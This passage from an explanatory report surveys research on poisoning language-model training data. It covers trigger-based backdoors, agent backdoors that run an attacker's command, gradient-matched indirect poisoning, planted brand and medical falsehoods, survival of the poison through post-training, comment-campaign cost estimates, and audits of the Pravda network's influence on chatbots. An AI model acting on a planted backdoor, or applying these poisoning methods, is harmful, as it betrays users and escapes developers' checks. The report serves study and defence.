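In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a point halfway through its original training. They included some examples that switched from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the backdoor's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

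The exception was when the researchers put many poisoned examples in the same batch. A model updates its parameters after each batch, and it needed more poisoned examples when they were concentrated this way. The researchers suspect that it has to make a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data before it learns the behaviour. Poisoned examples scattered across the web would rarely end up so concentrated.

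Clean text that a model had already read didn't protect it either. The researchers gave the same poison to copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean training, and all three learned the backdoor after about four batches of pure poison. (Each batch held about 1,000 examples, so this was far more poison than 250 documents.)

They found much the same pattern in fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, using between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. A formula they fitted to the results gives the success rate for a dataset of *n* examples, of which *β* are poisoned:

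success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

As *β* grows, 0.86^β shrinks towards zero, and the success rate approaches 86%. To reach 80%, the attacker would need about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 (3%), but only about 34 in a dataset of 100,000 (0.034%). Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so the exact numbers are not reliable outside the range they tested.

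The developer's settings can matter more than the size of the dataset. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service at different learning rates, which control how far the parameters move at each update. The attack needed 20 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time at the highest learning rate, and 90 at the lowest. The number of poisoned examples needed is therefore roughly constant for a given attack and training method, but no single number applies to every model.

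Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a narrow set of simple backdoors and that more complex behaviour might take more poisoned data. They also didn't establish whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic post-training, which the next section discusses.

Souly and colleagues' largest model, with 13 billion parameters, is small by current standards. If the same 250 documents were in Olmo 3's pretraining mix, they would make up about one token in 14 million, a share more than 20 times smaller than in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. Developers now also train on far more text for each parameter. The larger Olmo 3 model would train on about 180 tokens per parameter in one pass through the mix, while the most that Souly and colleagues tried was about 40. The result might well hold at that scale, since nothing in the data suggests a limit, but nobody seems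 to have published a direct test.

### A harder behaviour to plant

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more complicated behavior, a backdoor that makes an AI agent run a harmful command on its user's computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then post-trained the models on clean data and tested the finished agents.

With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never worked in models with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. The test favored the attacker, because it gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt produced the command. With 2,500 documents, the agents ran the command on at most 1.4% of prompts in the main test.

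With 50,000 documents, the success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, from the smallest model to the largest. These results don't fit either theory well. If the number of documents decided the outcome, all three models should have done about the same, and if the share decided it, the smallest model should have been the most affected, because it had the least clean data. Chance may explain much of this pattern, since the researchers ran each of these tests only once. When they ran one larger attack on the 4-billion-parameter model three times, the success rate varied from 3.8% to 20%.

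The behaviour was harder to learn than the earlier one, and the clean post-training may have weakened a backdoor that was present beforehand, so this isn't quite a failure to replicate the earlier finding. Hu and colleagues describe the near-constant number as a finding about simpler behaviours. But their results are a good reason not to assume that 250 documents can make a model do anything an attacker wants.

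In the same study, larger models were easier to poison. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, with all three sizes trained on the same amount of text, the success rate for one type of trigger rose from 13% in the smallest model to 93% in the largest. To explain their own result, Souly and colleagues similarly suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which could make up for the extra clean data. This can't be the whole explanation, because halving or doubling the clean data for a model of fixed size also made little difference.

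### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data. Under both theories, clean data can only weaken that effect or leave it unchanged.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two small open models on 600 examples in which a user named Michael asks for the name of a bird and gets one that went out of use long ago. When Michael then asked the models about other subjects, at most 10% of the answers sounded as if they came from the 19th century. Next, the researchers added 20,000 examples in which James or Alice asks for a bird and gets a name still in use today. The poisoned share of the data fell from 100% to about 3%, but the share of old-fashioned answers to Michael rose to 72% in one model and 77% in the other. Answers to other people rarely changed.

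Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone are ambiguous. Michael and the question about birds always appear together, so either could account for the old-fashioned answers. In a simple regression, the training data require only that

effect of the bird question + effect of Michael = 1

and the model tends to put most of the weight on the bird question. It then answers normally when Michael asks about something else. The clean examples contain the bird question without the old-fashioned answer, so the effect of the bird question must be about 0. That leaves Michael with an effect of about 1, and his name becomes a trigger that works on any subject.

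The number of poisoned examples still matters. When the researchers used 100 instead of 600 and kept the total the same, one of the models gave old-fashioned answers to Michael less than 8% of the time. But poisoning a larger share of the data can weaken the backdoor. In another experiment, where the total was fixed at 30,000 examples, the backdoor was strongest when 30% were poisoned and absent when all of them were.

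The kind of clean data also matters. Clean examples that closely resembled the poison strengthened the backdoor most, while unrelated instructions weakened it without removing it completely. This may help explain the fine-tuning results of Souly and colleagues. For every harmful request that had a trigger and a harmful answer, they included one that had no trigger and was refused, the kind of contrast Clarke and colleagues describe.

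### False claims and general damage

A trigger is often a phrase that appears almost nowhere else, so little in the training data contradicts what the poisoned text says about it. But a claim that one brake cable is better than another has to outweigh everything else in the training data about brake cables. The share of poisoned text plausibly matters more for such claims than for triggers, though probably as a share of the text on that subject, not of the whole training set. An attacker might need very little text to dominate an obscure topic.

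The available experiments on planted claims report the poison as a share of the training data, so they don't test this directly. Graf and colleagues measured how often models preferred the company or product that planted comments had favoured. Their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, preferred it 55.3% of the time without any poison. The comments raised that figure by 3.0 percentage points when they made up 0.001% of the training tokens, 9.5 points at 0.01%, and 18.6 points at 0.1%, so a hundred times as much poison had only about six times the effect.

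A given share of poisoned data had roughly the same effect before post-training in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. If this held for Olmo 3, an attacker using the smallest of those shares would need 59 million tokens, or about 1.1 million comments of 40 words, all of which would have to get through the filters. This would take much more work than planting 250 documents and would produce a fairly slight preference.

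False medical claims could do more harm. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Yang and colleagues planted medical misinformation in a popular training dataset. They concluded that even a small amount could produce models that endanger patients, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US government patient-safety site. The misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. In the table above, 250 documents made up about the same share of the 2-billion-parameter model's training data, but a result at one share can't show whether a fixed number of false articles would work at every scale.

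The poisoned medical models still did well on the standard tests that developers use to compare such models, so a developer who relied on the overall score would have had no reason to suspect poisoning. This may be because a test that covers all of medicine has few questions on the subjects an attacker chose.

Alber and colleagues therefore proposed checking a model's medical statements against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. *Data Poisoning a Threat to Medical LLMs* explains that this check doesn't depend on the model itself. It could catch around nine-tenths of the harmful content, according to *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*.

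An output check works whether a false statement came from an attacker, an honest mistake or a hallucination, but it needs a trustworthy database on the subject. Such databases exist for much of medicine but presumably not for bicycle parts. The tenth of false statements that the check misses could still be a lot of bad advice if many patients used the model, and the check would be hard to use if it also flagged many correct answers.

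Other attackers may simply want to make a model worse at everything, and here the share clearly matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on data with different poison rates and compared each with a matching clean model. They measured the damage, Δ, as the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, and found that it roughly followed a power law:

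Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poison rate, and C and *a* are numbers that changed with the size of the model and the length of training. The exponent *a* determines how much the damage falls when a developer removes some of the poison. Halving the poison rate removes three quarters of the damage if *a* is 2, but less than a third if *a* is 0.5.

Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent should normally be 2 if the model's best parameters shift smoothly as poison enters the data. Their trained models didn't follow that rule, so they looked for an explanation in a much simpler mathematical model, where clean data contain a few rare but very informative examples. A number *q* describes how quickly such examples become rarer as they become more extreme. In this model, the exponent is q/(q + 2) when the amount of data grows in proportion to model size, and 2 − 2/q when data are plentiful relative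 to model size.

If *q* is 4, for example, these exponents are 2/3 and 3/2. Making the poison 100 times rarer would reduce the damage about 22-fold in the first case and 1,000-fold in the second. More clean data could therefore be a good defence against general damage, even though it did little against the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted. However, the simplified model differs greatly from a real language model, and the researchers present the connection between the two as a hypothesis.

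### Poisoned datasets for post-training

Developers may download a post-training dataset whole from a public repository, in which case the attacker doesn't need to get past a crawler or a web-page filter. In the invented dataset of 40,000 patient questions with nurses' answers, 250 poisoned rows would be only 0.6%, and its publisher could include as many as they liked.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of attack on AI agents in *Malice in Agentland*. Developers often train agents on traces, which are step-by-step records of another agent doing a task, including what it saw on a web page and what it clicked. In the first of the study's three scenarios, the attacker poses as a data provider and supplies traces in which the agent does something harmful after a trigger appears.

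The researchers used about 4,000 traces of an agent handling requests for an online shop, plus a public dataset of web-browsing traces. They mixed in different proportions of poisoned traces and fine-tuned small open models on the result. Across the study, poisoning as few as 2% of the traces produced agents that leaked confidential user information more than 80% of the time when the trigger was present. In the shop dataset, 2% would be about 80 traces.

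The poisoned agents also seemed to perform better. With half of the shop traces poisoned, one model completed 39% of its tasks, compared with 23% before fine-tuning. The useful examples in the dataset probably account for this, and a fairer comparison would be with a model fine-tuned on clean traces alone. But a developer who saw the improvement might reasonably conclude that the dataset was good. Two automatic screening tools flagged poisoned traces about as rarely as clean ones.

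*Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports a similar figure for datasets of worked reasoning, which developers use to teach models to solve problems step by step. The attack's success rate rose from 0% with clean data to more than 80% when 2% of the examples were poisoned, while scores on ordinary tests held up. The success rate also rose with more training passes over the dataset. Developers commonly repeat small datasets, so a model may train on each poisoned example several times.

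Some attacks need even less poisoned data. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) started with Dolly-15k, a public collection of about 15,000 instructions and answers, and added prompts in African American Vernacular English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, paired with toxic replies. In one set of tests, adding about 40 of these poisoned examples to 4,000 of the originals (a poison rate of 1%) noticeably increased the toxicity of a small model's answers to prompts in that dialect. Its answers to the same prompts in standard American English changed much less.

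People who write in the dialect would get worse answers without having to type a secret phrase. A tester who wrote only in standard English could easily miss the problem.

These three studies describe their attacks mainly by poison rate. A rate of 2% is much higher than the tiny shares in pretraining, but in datasets this small it can mean fewer than 100 examples, which is close to the numbers that Souly and colleagues found for fine-tuning. If the number of poisoned examples matters rather than their share, mixing a suspect dataset into a much larger one won't make it safe. A developer who added thousands of genuine medical questions to the nurses' dataset might even help the attacker, because the trigger would stand out more against the clean examples.

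## Whether poisoning survives later training

Most models go through post-training before people use them, usually on data that has been checked more carefully than a web crawl can be. Post-training changes the same parameters that the poison changed, so it might remove the poison's effects. If it reliably did, poisoned web pages would be a much smaller problem, and developers could concentrate on vetting their post-training data.

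### Why post-training might remove poison

Post-training has up to three stages: supervised fine-tuning (also called instruction tuning) on sample conversations, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. An update in the first stage looks roughly like this:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient of the error on clean examples

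The gradient describes how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly, so subtracting it makes the error smaller.

Later training on clean examples alone can make a planted behaviour fade. The examples may contradict the behaviour, or the updates may accidentally damage it by changing parameters that it shares with other behaviours.

Suppose planted comments have taught a model to prefer one brand of brake cable. Later training on conversations in which an assistant compares products fairly will work against that preference, perhaps even if none of them mentions brake cables. A backdoor is harder to correct this way. If its trigger is a string that nobody normally types, no clean conversation will contain it, so the model never makes the mistake during later training and the updates have no error to correct.

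Later training can weaken a backdoor even when it isn't meant to. When Souly and colleagues kept training poisoned models on clean text, the backdoor that switched the models' output from English to German slowly weakened. But post-training is short compared with pretraining. Hu and colleagues, who planted a backdoor in AI agents, used about 1,700 GPU hours to pretrain their largest model and about 100 to post-train it.

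### The first systematic test

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether poison added in pretraining persists in a finished chatbot. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference training, using clean conversations meant to make the models helpful and safe.

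The poisoned documents imitated chats between a user and an assistant. A real attacker wouldn't know how the developer would format conversations in post-training, so the researchers copied the formats of five other models and made sure none matched their own.

Three of the four attacks tested persisted through post-training. The strongest made the model produce nonsense when a prompt contained a trigger. After both stages of post-training, poisoned models still did this on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger. On prompts without the trigger, their answers were as coherent as a clean model's.

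Another trigger made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose a company's private instructions. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, the trigger revealed more of the prompt than a well-known handwritten trick did with clean models. The third attack that persisted had no trigger. It biased the models towards one product over another, or towards false comparisons such as California being larger than Texas, and the finished chatbots still favoured the planted answers.

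The attack that failed was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones by the researchers' measure, although the trigger often made them produce incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which had about 5% of a full training run, may not have been capable enough to learn such a complicated behaviour. In an earlier experiment, Sleeper Agents, backdoors survived safety training, but the researchers had planted them by fine-tuning a finished model on large amounts of bad data.

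Zhang and colleagues also tried the nonsense attack with less poison. It worked about as well at 0.01% of the tokens as at 0.1%, and it still clearly persisted at 0.001%. They didn't test the other three attacks at these lower rates. Producing nonsense is probably the easiest of the four behaviours to learn, so 0.001% may well be too little for the others.

### Poison that never shows the behaviour

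In all four attacks, the poisoned text contains examples of the behaviour the attacker wants, so a developer who knew what to look for could search the training data for them. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can also learn something that appears nowhere in its training data, which they call indirect data poisoning.

They had a harmless purpose, which was to let the owner of a dataset check whether somebody had trained a model on it. The owner chooses a secret prompt made of random tokens and a secret response of a few more random tokens, then publishes the dataset with some specially made text mixed in. If a model later completes the secret prompt with the secret response, it was almost certainly trained on that dataset.

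To make the text, the researchers took a model they had already trained and computed the gradient for the secret prompt and response, which gives the direction in which training on them would move the parameters. They then searched for other text that would move the parameters in nearly the same direction, by maximising

match = cos(gradient from the secret, gradient from the poisoned text)

The match is 1 if the two directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. Training a new model on the poisoned text changes it somewhat as training on the secret would, even though the poisoned text and the secret share no phrases.

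In one set of tests, the poison made up 0.003% of the training tokens, or about 300,000 tokens for the largest model. The researchers measured what share of the response's five tokens were among the model's 20 most likely guesses at each point. That share was 20% for a model with 135 million parameters, 80% for one with 360 million and 100% for one with 1.4 billion.

A 2026 version of the paper added a test of later training. Bouaziz and colleagues trained the poisoned models on another billion tokens of clean text, and all three scores stayed the same.

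That is a fairly weak test of persistence, because the extra training used text from the same collection as the pretraining data and didn't specifically teach the model to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. The researchers leave post-training for later work. The method would also be awkward for an attacker, because it requires training a similar model first and produces poisoned text that looks like a jumble of unrelated words, which an ordinary quality filter can remove. But the method does mean that a developer can't rule out a planted behaviour by searching the training data for examples of it.

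### Brand preferences that faded

Graf and colleagues used poison that was much closer to what a visitor might write under a blog post. They took three pairs of competitors, such as Citroën and Renault, from earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, and wrote short questions and answers that always favoured the same company in each pair. They trained models of five sizes on web text containing this poison, then fine-tuned them on clean conversations from Olmo 3's post-training data.

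To measure the effect, they gave each model new questions and compared the likelihood it assigned to an answer favouring the attacker's company with the likelihood of the same answer with the names swapped. The table shows how many percentage points more often the poisoned models preferred the attacker's company than clean models of the same size, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned:

| Parameters | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Share of the effect kept |
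|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Before fine-tuning, the preference was about equally strong in models of every size. Fine-tuning removed most of it, and the two largest models kept less than 15% of it.

The larger models lost more of the effect even though they had trained on more poisoned tokens. Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on about 52 million poisoned tokens and the smallest on 2.6 million.

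In the largest model, the effect that remained after fine-tuning is hard to distinguish from chance. The model preferred the attacker's company 2.6 points more often than a clean model did when 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned, and 2.3 points more often when only 0.001% were. If these differences came mainly from the poison, a hundred times as much of it should probably have had a larger effect. When the researchers removed the question and answer labels from the text, so that it looked more like an ordinary comment, the fine-tuned model scored 0.3 points below the clean one.

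This is encouraging for developers, but a preference of two or three points could be worth money to a company if millions of people asked a chatbot what to buy. The test also compared the likelihoods of prepared answers, so it doesn't show how often a chatbot would recommend the company when writing its own answers. And 1.3 billion parameters is small for a modern model, so the trend might not continue in larger ones.

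### An agent backdoor that grew stronger

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues reported the opposite trend for their backdoor, which makes an AI agent run an attacker's command. They poisoned 0.1% of the 100 billion tokens used to pretrain each model, then turned the models into agents using clean data and all three stages of post-training.

They used two kinds of trigger. One was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could turn up naturally in a request from someone at that company. The other was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, such as on a web page. The researchers gave each finished agent about 1,000 prompts containing a trigger and let it try each one 32 times:

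| Parameters | Company name: at least once in 32 tries | Company name: average single try | Rare string: at least once in 32 tries | Rare string: average single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The figures for 32 tries are much higher because they count any prompt on which the agent runs the command at least once. If an agent runs the command 5% of the time on some prompt, the chance of it doing so at least once in 32 tries is 1 − 0.95^32, or about 81%. The 32-try figure is a reasonable measure of the danger to a company whose staff use the agent all day, while the average for a single try better describes the risk in any one request.

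The rare string was a much less effective trigger than the company name. The prompts may explain part of the gap. Hu and colleagues put the string in a short note attached to an unrelated task, so the agent had no obvious reason to run the command. The company name appeared in requests to set up software, where running such a command would fit the task better.

Post-training also made this backdoor easier to see. After pretraining, the largest model ran the command at least once on 30% of the prompts with the company name. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 92%, and the other two stages barely changed it. A model that has only been pretrained can't hold a conversation or issue commands in the right format. Fine-tuning taught it both, which let it act on what it had learned from the poison. A developer who tested the model only before post-training could have badly underestimated the danger.

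Clean models never ran the command. The poisoned agents almost never ran it without a trigger, and they did about as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

The poison's success depended heavily on how the researchers wrote it. In one version, each document imitated a chat in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant answered with the command. In the other, the documents were ordinary technical writing, such as notes on a software change, that stated the connection between the trigger and the command as a fact. With the company-name trigger, the technical documents worked on 92.7% of prompts in the largest model, compared with 3.2% for the imitation chats.

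Hu and colleagues suggest that imitation chats teach the agent a way of responding, which real conversations in post-training can overwrite. A stated fact is more like background knowledge, which the agent can still use after learning a new way to respond. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. If it is right, developers would have more trouble with facts stated in ordinary technical writing, which is also harder to filter out than imitation chats.

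The exact percentages are less certain than the overall trend. The researchers trained each model three times, and the 1.7-billion-parameter agent's result with the company name ranged from 24% to 84%, while the largest agent's ranged from 88% to 97%.

### Why the results on model size disagree

Graf and colleagues found that larger models lost more of the planted behaviour, while Hu and colleagues found the opposite. Both results could be correct, because the experiments differed in several ways.

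Whether poisoning survives later training probably depends most on the kind of behaviour it teaches. A brand preference affects every answer on the subject, so training a model to give balanced answers can weaken it, but a rule that applies only after a trigger never comes up in clean training. Larger models seem to learn more from each example, which would help them learn both the poisoned behaviour and any correction. A brand preference would then fade faster in a larger model, while a triggered rule would be stronger than in a smaller one.

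The results from Zhang and colleagues partly support this idea. They tested triggered and untriggered attacks on the same models with the same post-training, and the only clear effect of size was that larger models were more vulnerable to the trigger that made them repeat their prompts. But their untriggered brand preferences also persisted after two stages of post-training, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The choice of post-training data may matter as much as the kind of attack, since Zhang and colleagues used two older public collections of conversations, while Graf and colleagues used newer ones.

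The format of the poison is another possible explanation. Graf and colleagues always wrote it as a question followed by an answer, which resembles the imitation chats that worked poorly for Hu and colleagues. A brand claim written as a plain statement of fact might survive better. None of these researchers tested that, though the experiment would take fairly few resources.

The measures differ too, but that alone can't explain the disagreement. Counting an attack as successful if at least one of 32 tries works makes a weak backdoor look stronger, but the success rate for a single try also rises with size, from 0.7% to 50.9%.

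The two groups also chose the amount of training text differently. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same text, about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest. Graf and colleagues kept the number of tokens per parameter constant, so their larger models trained on more text and more poison. When Hu and colleagues instead gave larger models more text and kept the number of poisoned documents fixed, the results no longer rose steadily with model size, though they ran each of these tests only once.

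Zhang and colleagues say the effect of model size on vulnerability to poisoning is an open question. They cite three earlier studies that found larger models easier to poison and one that found no clear relationship.

We don't yet know whether poisoning survives later training in the models that most people use, which have far more than 7 billion parameters and go through much more post-training. The reinforcement learning in Hu and colleagues' experiment used only 200 tasks, and none of these experiments included a midtraining stage like Olmo 3's. Zhang and colleagues propose that AI companies deliberately plant harmless backdoors in their own large models and check whether they survive. This would give a much better answer than extrapolating from small models, at little extra cost to a company already training the model.

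### How much of this poison comments could deliver

The experiments show the effect of poison that is already in the training data. An attacker who posts comments on other people's websites also has to get enough poison into that data.

In a training set of 100 billion tokens, 0.1% is 100 million tokens and 0.0005%, the lowest rate at which Hu and colleagues' backdoor still worked, is 500,000. The test comments that Graf and colleagues put through Olmo 3's filters averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. Their estimate that 0.13% of attempts succeed applies to random pages, but on pages that accept comments the figure is about 4%. The number of comments an attacker would have to post is therefore

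comments to post = poisoned tokens needed ÷ 50 ÷ 0.04

This gives the following totals:

| Amount of poison | Tokens | Comments in the training set | Comments to post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of 100 billion tokens | 100 million | 2 million | 50 million |
| 0.001% | 1 million | 20,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.0005% | 500,000 | 10,000 | 250,000 |

These rough figures assume that the developer uses all the text that passes the filters, which is reasonable here because one monthly Common Crawl archive would yield very roughly 100 billion tokens after filtering. They also assume that every comment appears on the site, so moderation and spam filters would raise the totals.

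The most alarming results used a poisoning rate of 0.1%, which an attacker probably couldn't reach through comments alone. About 73 million pages in one archive accept comments, and the attacker would need to post on more than two thirds of them, which somebody would surely notice.

A campaign of 250,000 comments is much more realistic, but the experiments suggest that it would have little effect after post-training. Hu and colleagues' largest agent, trained with 500,000 poisoned tokens, responded to the rare string in only about 0.07% of single tries, and at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts. They tested the more effective company-name trigger with this much poison only in the two smaller models, and neither ran the command once training was finished. At the lowest poisoning rate Graf and colleagues tested, their largest model trained on a similar amount of poison, and a preference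 of 2.3 points remained after fine-tuning.

The nonsense attack is the main exception. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it persisted with 1 million poisoned tokens, or about 500,000 posted comments. But nonsense comments are more likely to be deleted as spam, and having a model rewrite web pages before training would remove nearly all of them. Brand claims usually survive rewriting, but they seem to fade more in post-training. An attacker therefore has some difficulty finding a message that both reaches the training set and survives post-training.

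The effect of a larger training set is less clear. The totals in the table stay the same if the number of poisoned tokens matters, but if their share of the training data matters, an attacker would need 59 times as many comments for Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens, or about 15 million for the lowest rate. The attacker could spread the comments over several years, since Olmo 3's developers combined 104 archives.

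The 250 comments that Graf and colleagues take as a target also contain far less poison than the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used:

| | Tokens in each | Tokens in 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues' documents | 1,680 | 420,000 |
| Hu and colleagues' documents | about 200 | about 50,000 |
| Comments of 37.5 words | about 50 | about 12,500 |

The random tokens in each of Souly and colleagues' documents gave the model hundreds of chances to learn that nonsense follows the trigger. A short comment would have room for a few dozen random tokens. An attacker would have to post about 210,000 comments to supply as many tokens as the 250 documents did.

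However, the number of training updates that include some poison may matter more than the number of poisoned tokens. If so, 250 comments scattered through the training data might do better than their length suggests, because they would reach about as many updates as 250 long documents. Nobody seems to have tested this by planting the same backdoor with short and long documents. The closest evidence comes from Hu and colleagues, whose 250 shorter documents never produced a working backdoor, but they were also trying to plant a harder behaviour.

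Souly and colleagues also measured their backdoors before any post-training. They found that 250 documents were enough to backdoor a freshly pretrained model, but even an attacker who copied those documents exactly couldn't be sure that the backdoor would still work in the finished chatbot.

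## What has been observed in deployed chatbots and on the live web

Nobody seems to have shown that text planted on the web changed a commercial model through training. To prove this, researchers would have to show that somebody published the text to influence models, that it entered the training set, and that it changed the model's behavior. They have found good evidence for each, but in different cases.

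A chatbot repeating a planted falsehood doesn't prove that its training data was poisoned, because it may have just found the page in a web search. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who spent 20 minutes on a fake article that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini app was repeating it. Companies don't retrain their models overnight, so despite Schneier's title, Gemini almost certainly retrieved the article from the web.

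### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that only republish material from Telegram channels, Russian state media and official websites. The French agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea that the EU later sanctioned. CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) counts just over 15 million articles on 88 websites in 47 languages between June 2023 and October 28, 2026, with about 18,000 more appearing each day.

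NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published the first widely cited audit of the network's effect on chatbots. The audit, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), gives a figure of 3.6 million articles for 2024 alone, while CheckFirst's yearly figures allow for at most about 3 million from June 2023 to the end of 2024. CheckFirst removed likely duplicates, which may explain the gap.

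Sadeghi and Blachez say that the network publishes for AI models rather than human readers. This is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial, and none of it is a statement by the people who run the network. Sadeghi and Blachez quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told Russian officials in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The network's English site also gives crawlers a full map of its pages, but so do many ordinary websites.

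### What the audits found

*Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda* (Shumlianskyi, 2025) reports that NewsGuard's March 2025 audit tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. NewsGuard puts each claim to a chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone trying to produce propaganda. This gave 450 answers in all. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and were inconclusive in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

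Two months later, the chatbots failed 24% of the time on claims from the same network, according to NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025). That figure includes non-responses. If the inconclusive answers in March were also non-responses, the comparable figure for March was nearly 52%, so either the chatbots had improved a great deal or the new claims were easier to recognise.

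NewsGuard's broader audits, which cover all kinds of false news claims, show no such improvement. The rate rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, according to *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), and was a little over 28% in January 2026, according to the *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

In late April 2026, NewsGuard tested the free version of Anthropic's Claude on ten pro-Kremlin claims. Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026), in *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem*, report that it repeated the claims in three of 20 answers to prompts written like those of typical users, and in two of ten answers to propaganda requests. It cited the Russian broadcaster RT and three sites in the Pravda network. For example, Claude confirmed an invented report that 450 Ukrainians a month were dying crossing a river into Hungary to avoid the draft, and linked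 to the network's Slovak site.

Marchl and colleagues call this a sharp increase because Claude had cited Russian state-affiliated sources in 4% of answers to similar prompts in seven earlier audits. But with only 20 prompts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 38%, so the increase may be due to chance. Anthropic asked for the methodology but didn't answer NewsGuard's questions before publication.

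A joint test by NPR and NewsGuard in August 2026 had more reassuring results. They asked 30 questions about false narratives spread by foreign states, and NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly pushed back. The AI summaries above search results did worse, but they also pushed back in a majority of cases.

### Gaps in reliable coverage

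Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) make the most thorough challenge to NewsGuard's conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*). They distinguish "LLM grooming", flooding the web with falsehoods so that models will absorb them, from data voids, subjects that reliable sources barely cover. A chatbot that searches for such a subject may find only bad sources, even if nobody intended to mislead it.

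On April 22, 2025, researchers in Manchester and Bern put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They used four separate sessions of each chatbot in each city, which gave 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report. Three were about widely debunked stories, such as the claim that US laboratories are developing biological weapons in Ukraine, and five were about narrow claims found only in Pravda stories.

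Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. 34 answers (8%) linked to a Pravda site, but only four of them used the link to support a false claim. All 34 were answers to NewsGuard's questions or the narrow ones, and none of the 96 answers about the widely debunked stories contained a Pravda link.

Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda links in answers to all kinds of questions. They note that the network translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, whether or not Western media cover the subject, whereas a campaign designed to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure topics. Users would therefore rarely see this material unless they asked very specific questions about neglected subjects. They add that exaggerating the Kremlin's success can help its propagandists justify their budgets and can make people distrust reliable news as well.

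This is good evidence that the network hadn't changed what chatbots said about well-known stories, but weaker evidence against deliberate influence on what they said about obscure ones. A network that posts 18,000 articles a day will fill many data voids without targeting them, and a newly invented event has no reliable coverage. A commentary in Riddle likewise argues that the two sets of findings don't contradict each other.

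Data voids don't fully explain the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 and never linked to a Pravda site. Those answers could have come from other websites, guesses or training. Alyukov and colleagues say they can't fully rule out hallucination but think it unlikely, partly because several chatbots made the same mistakes.

### Why the rates differ so much

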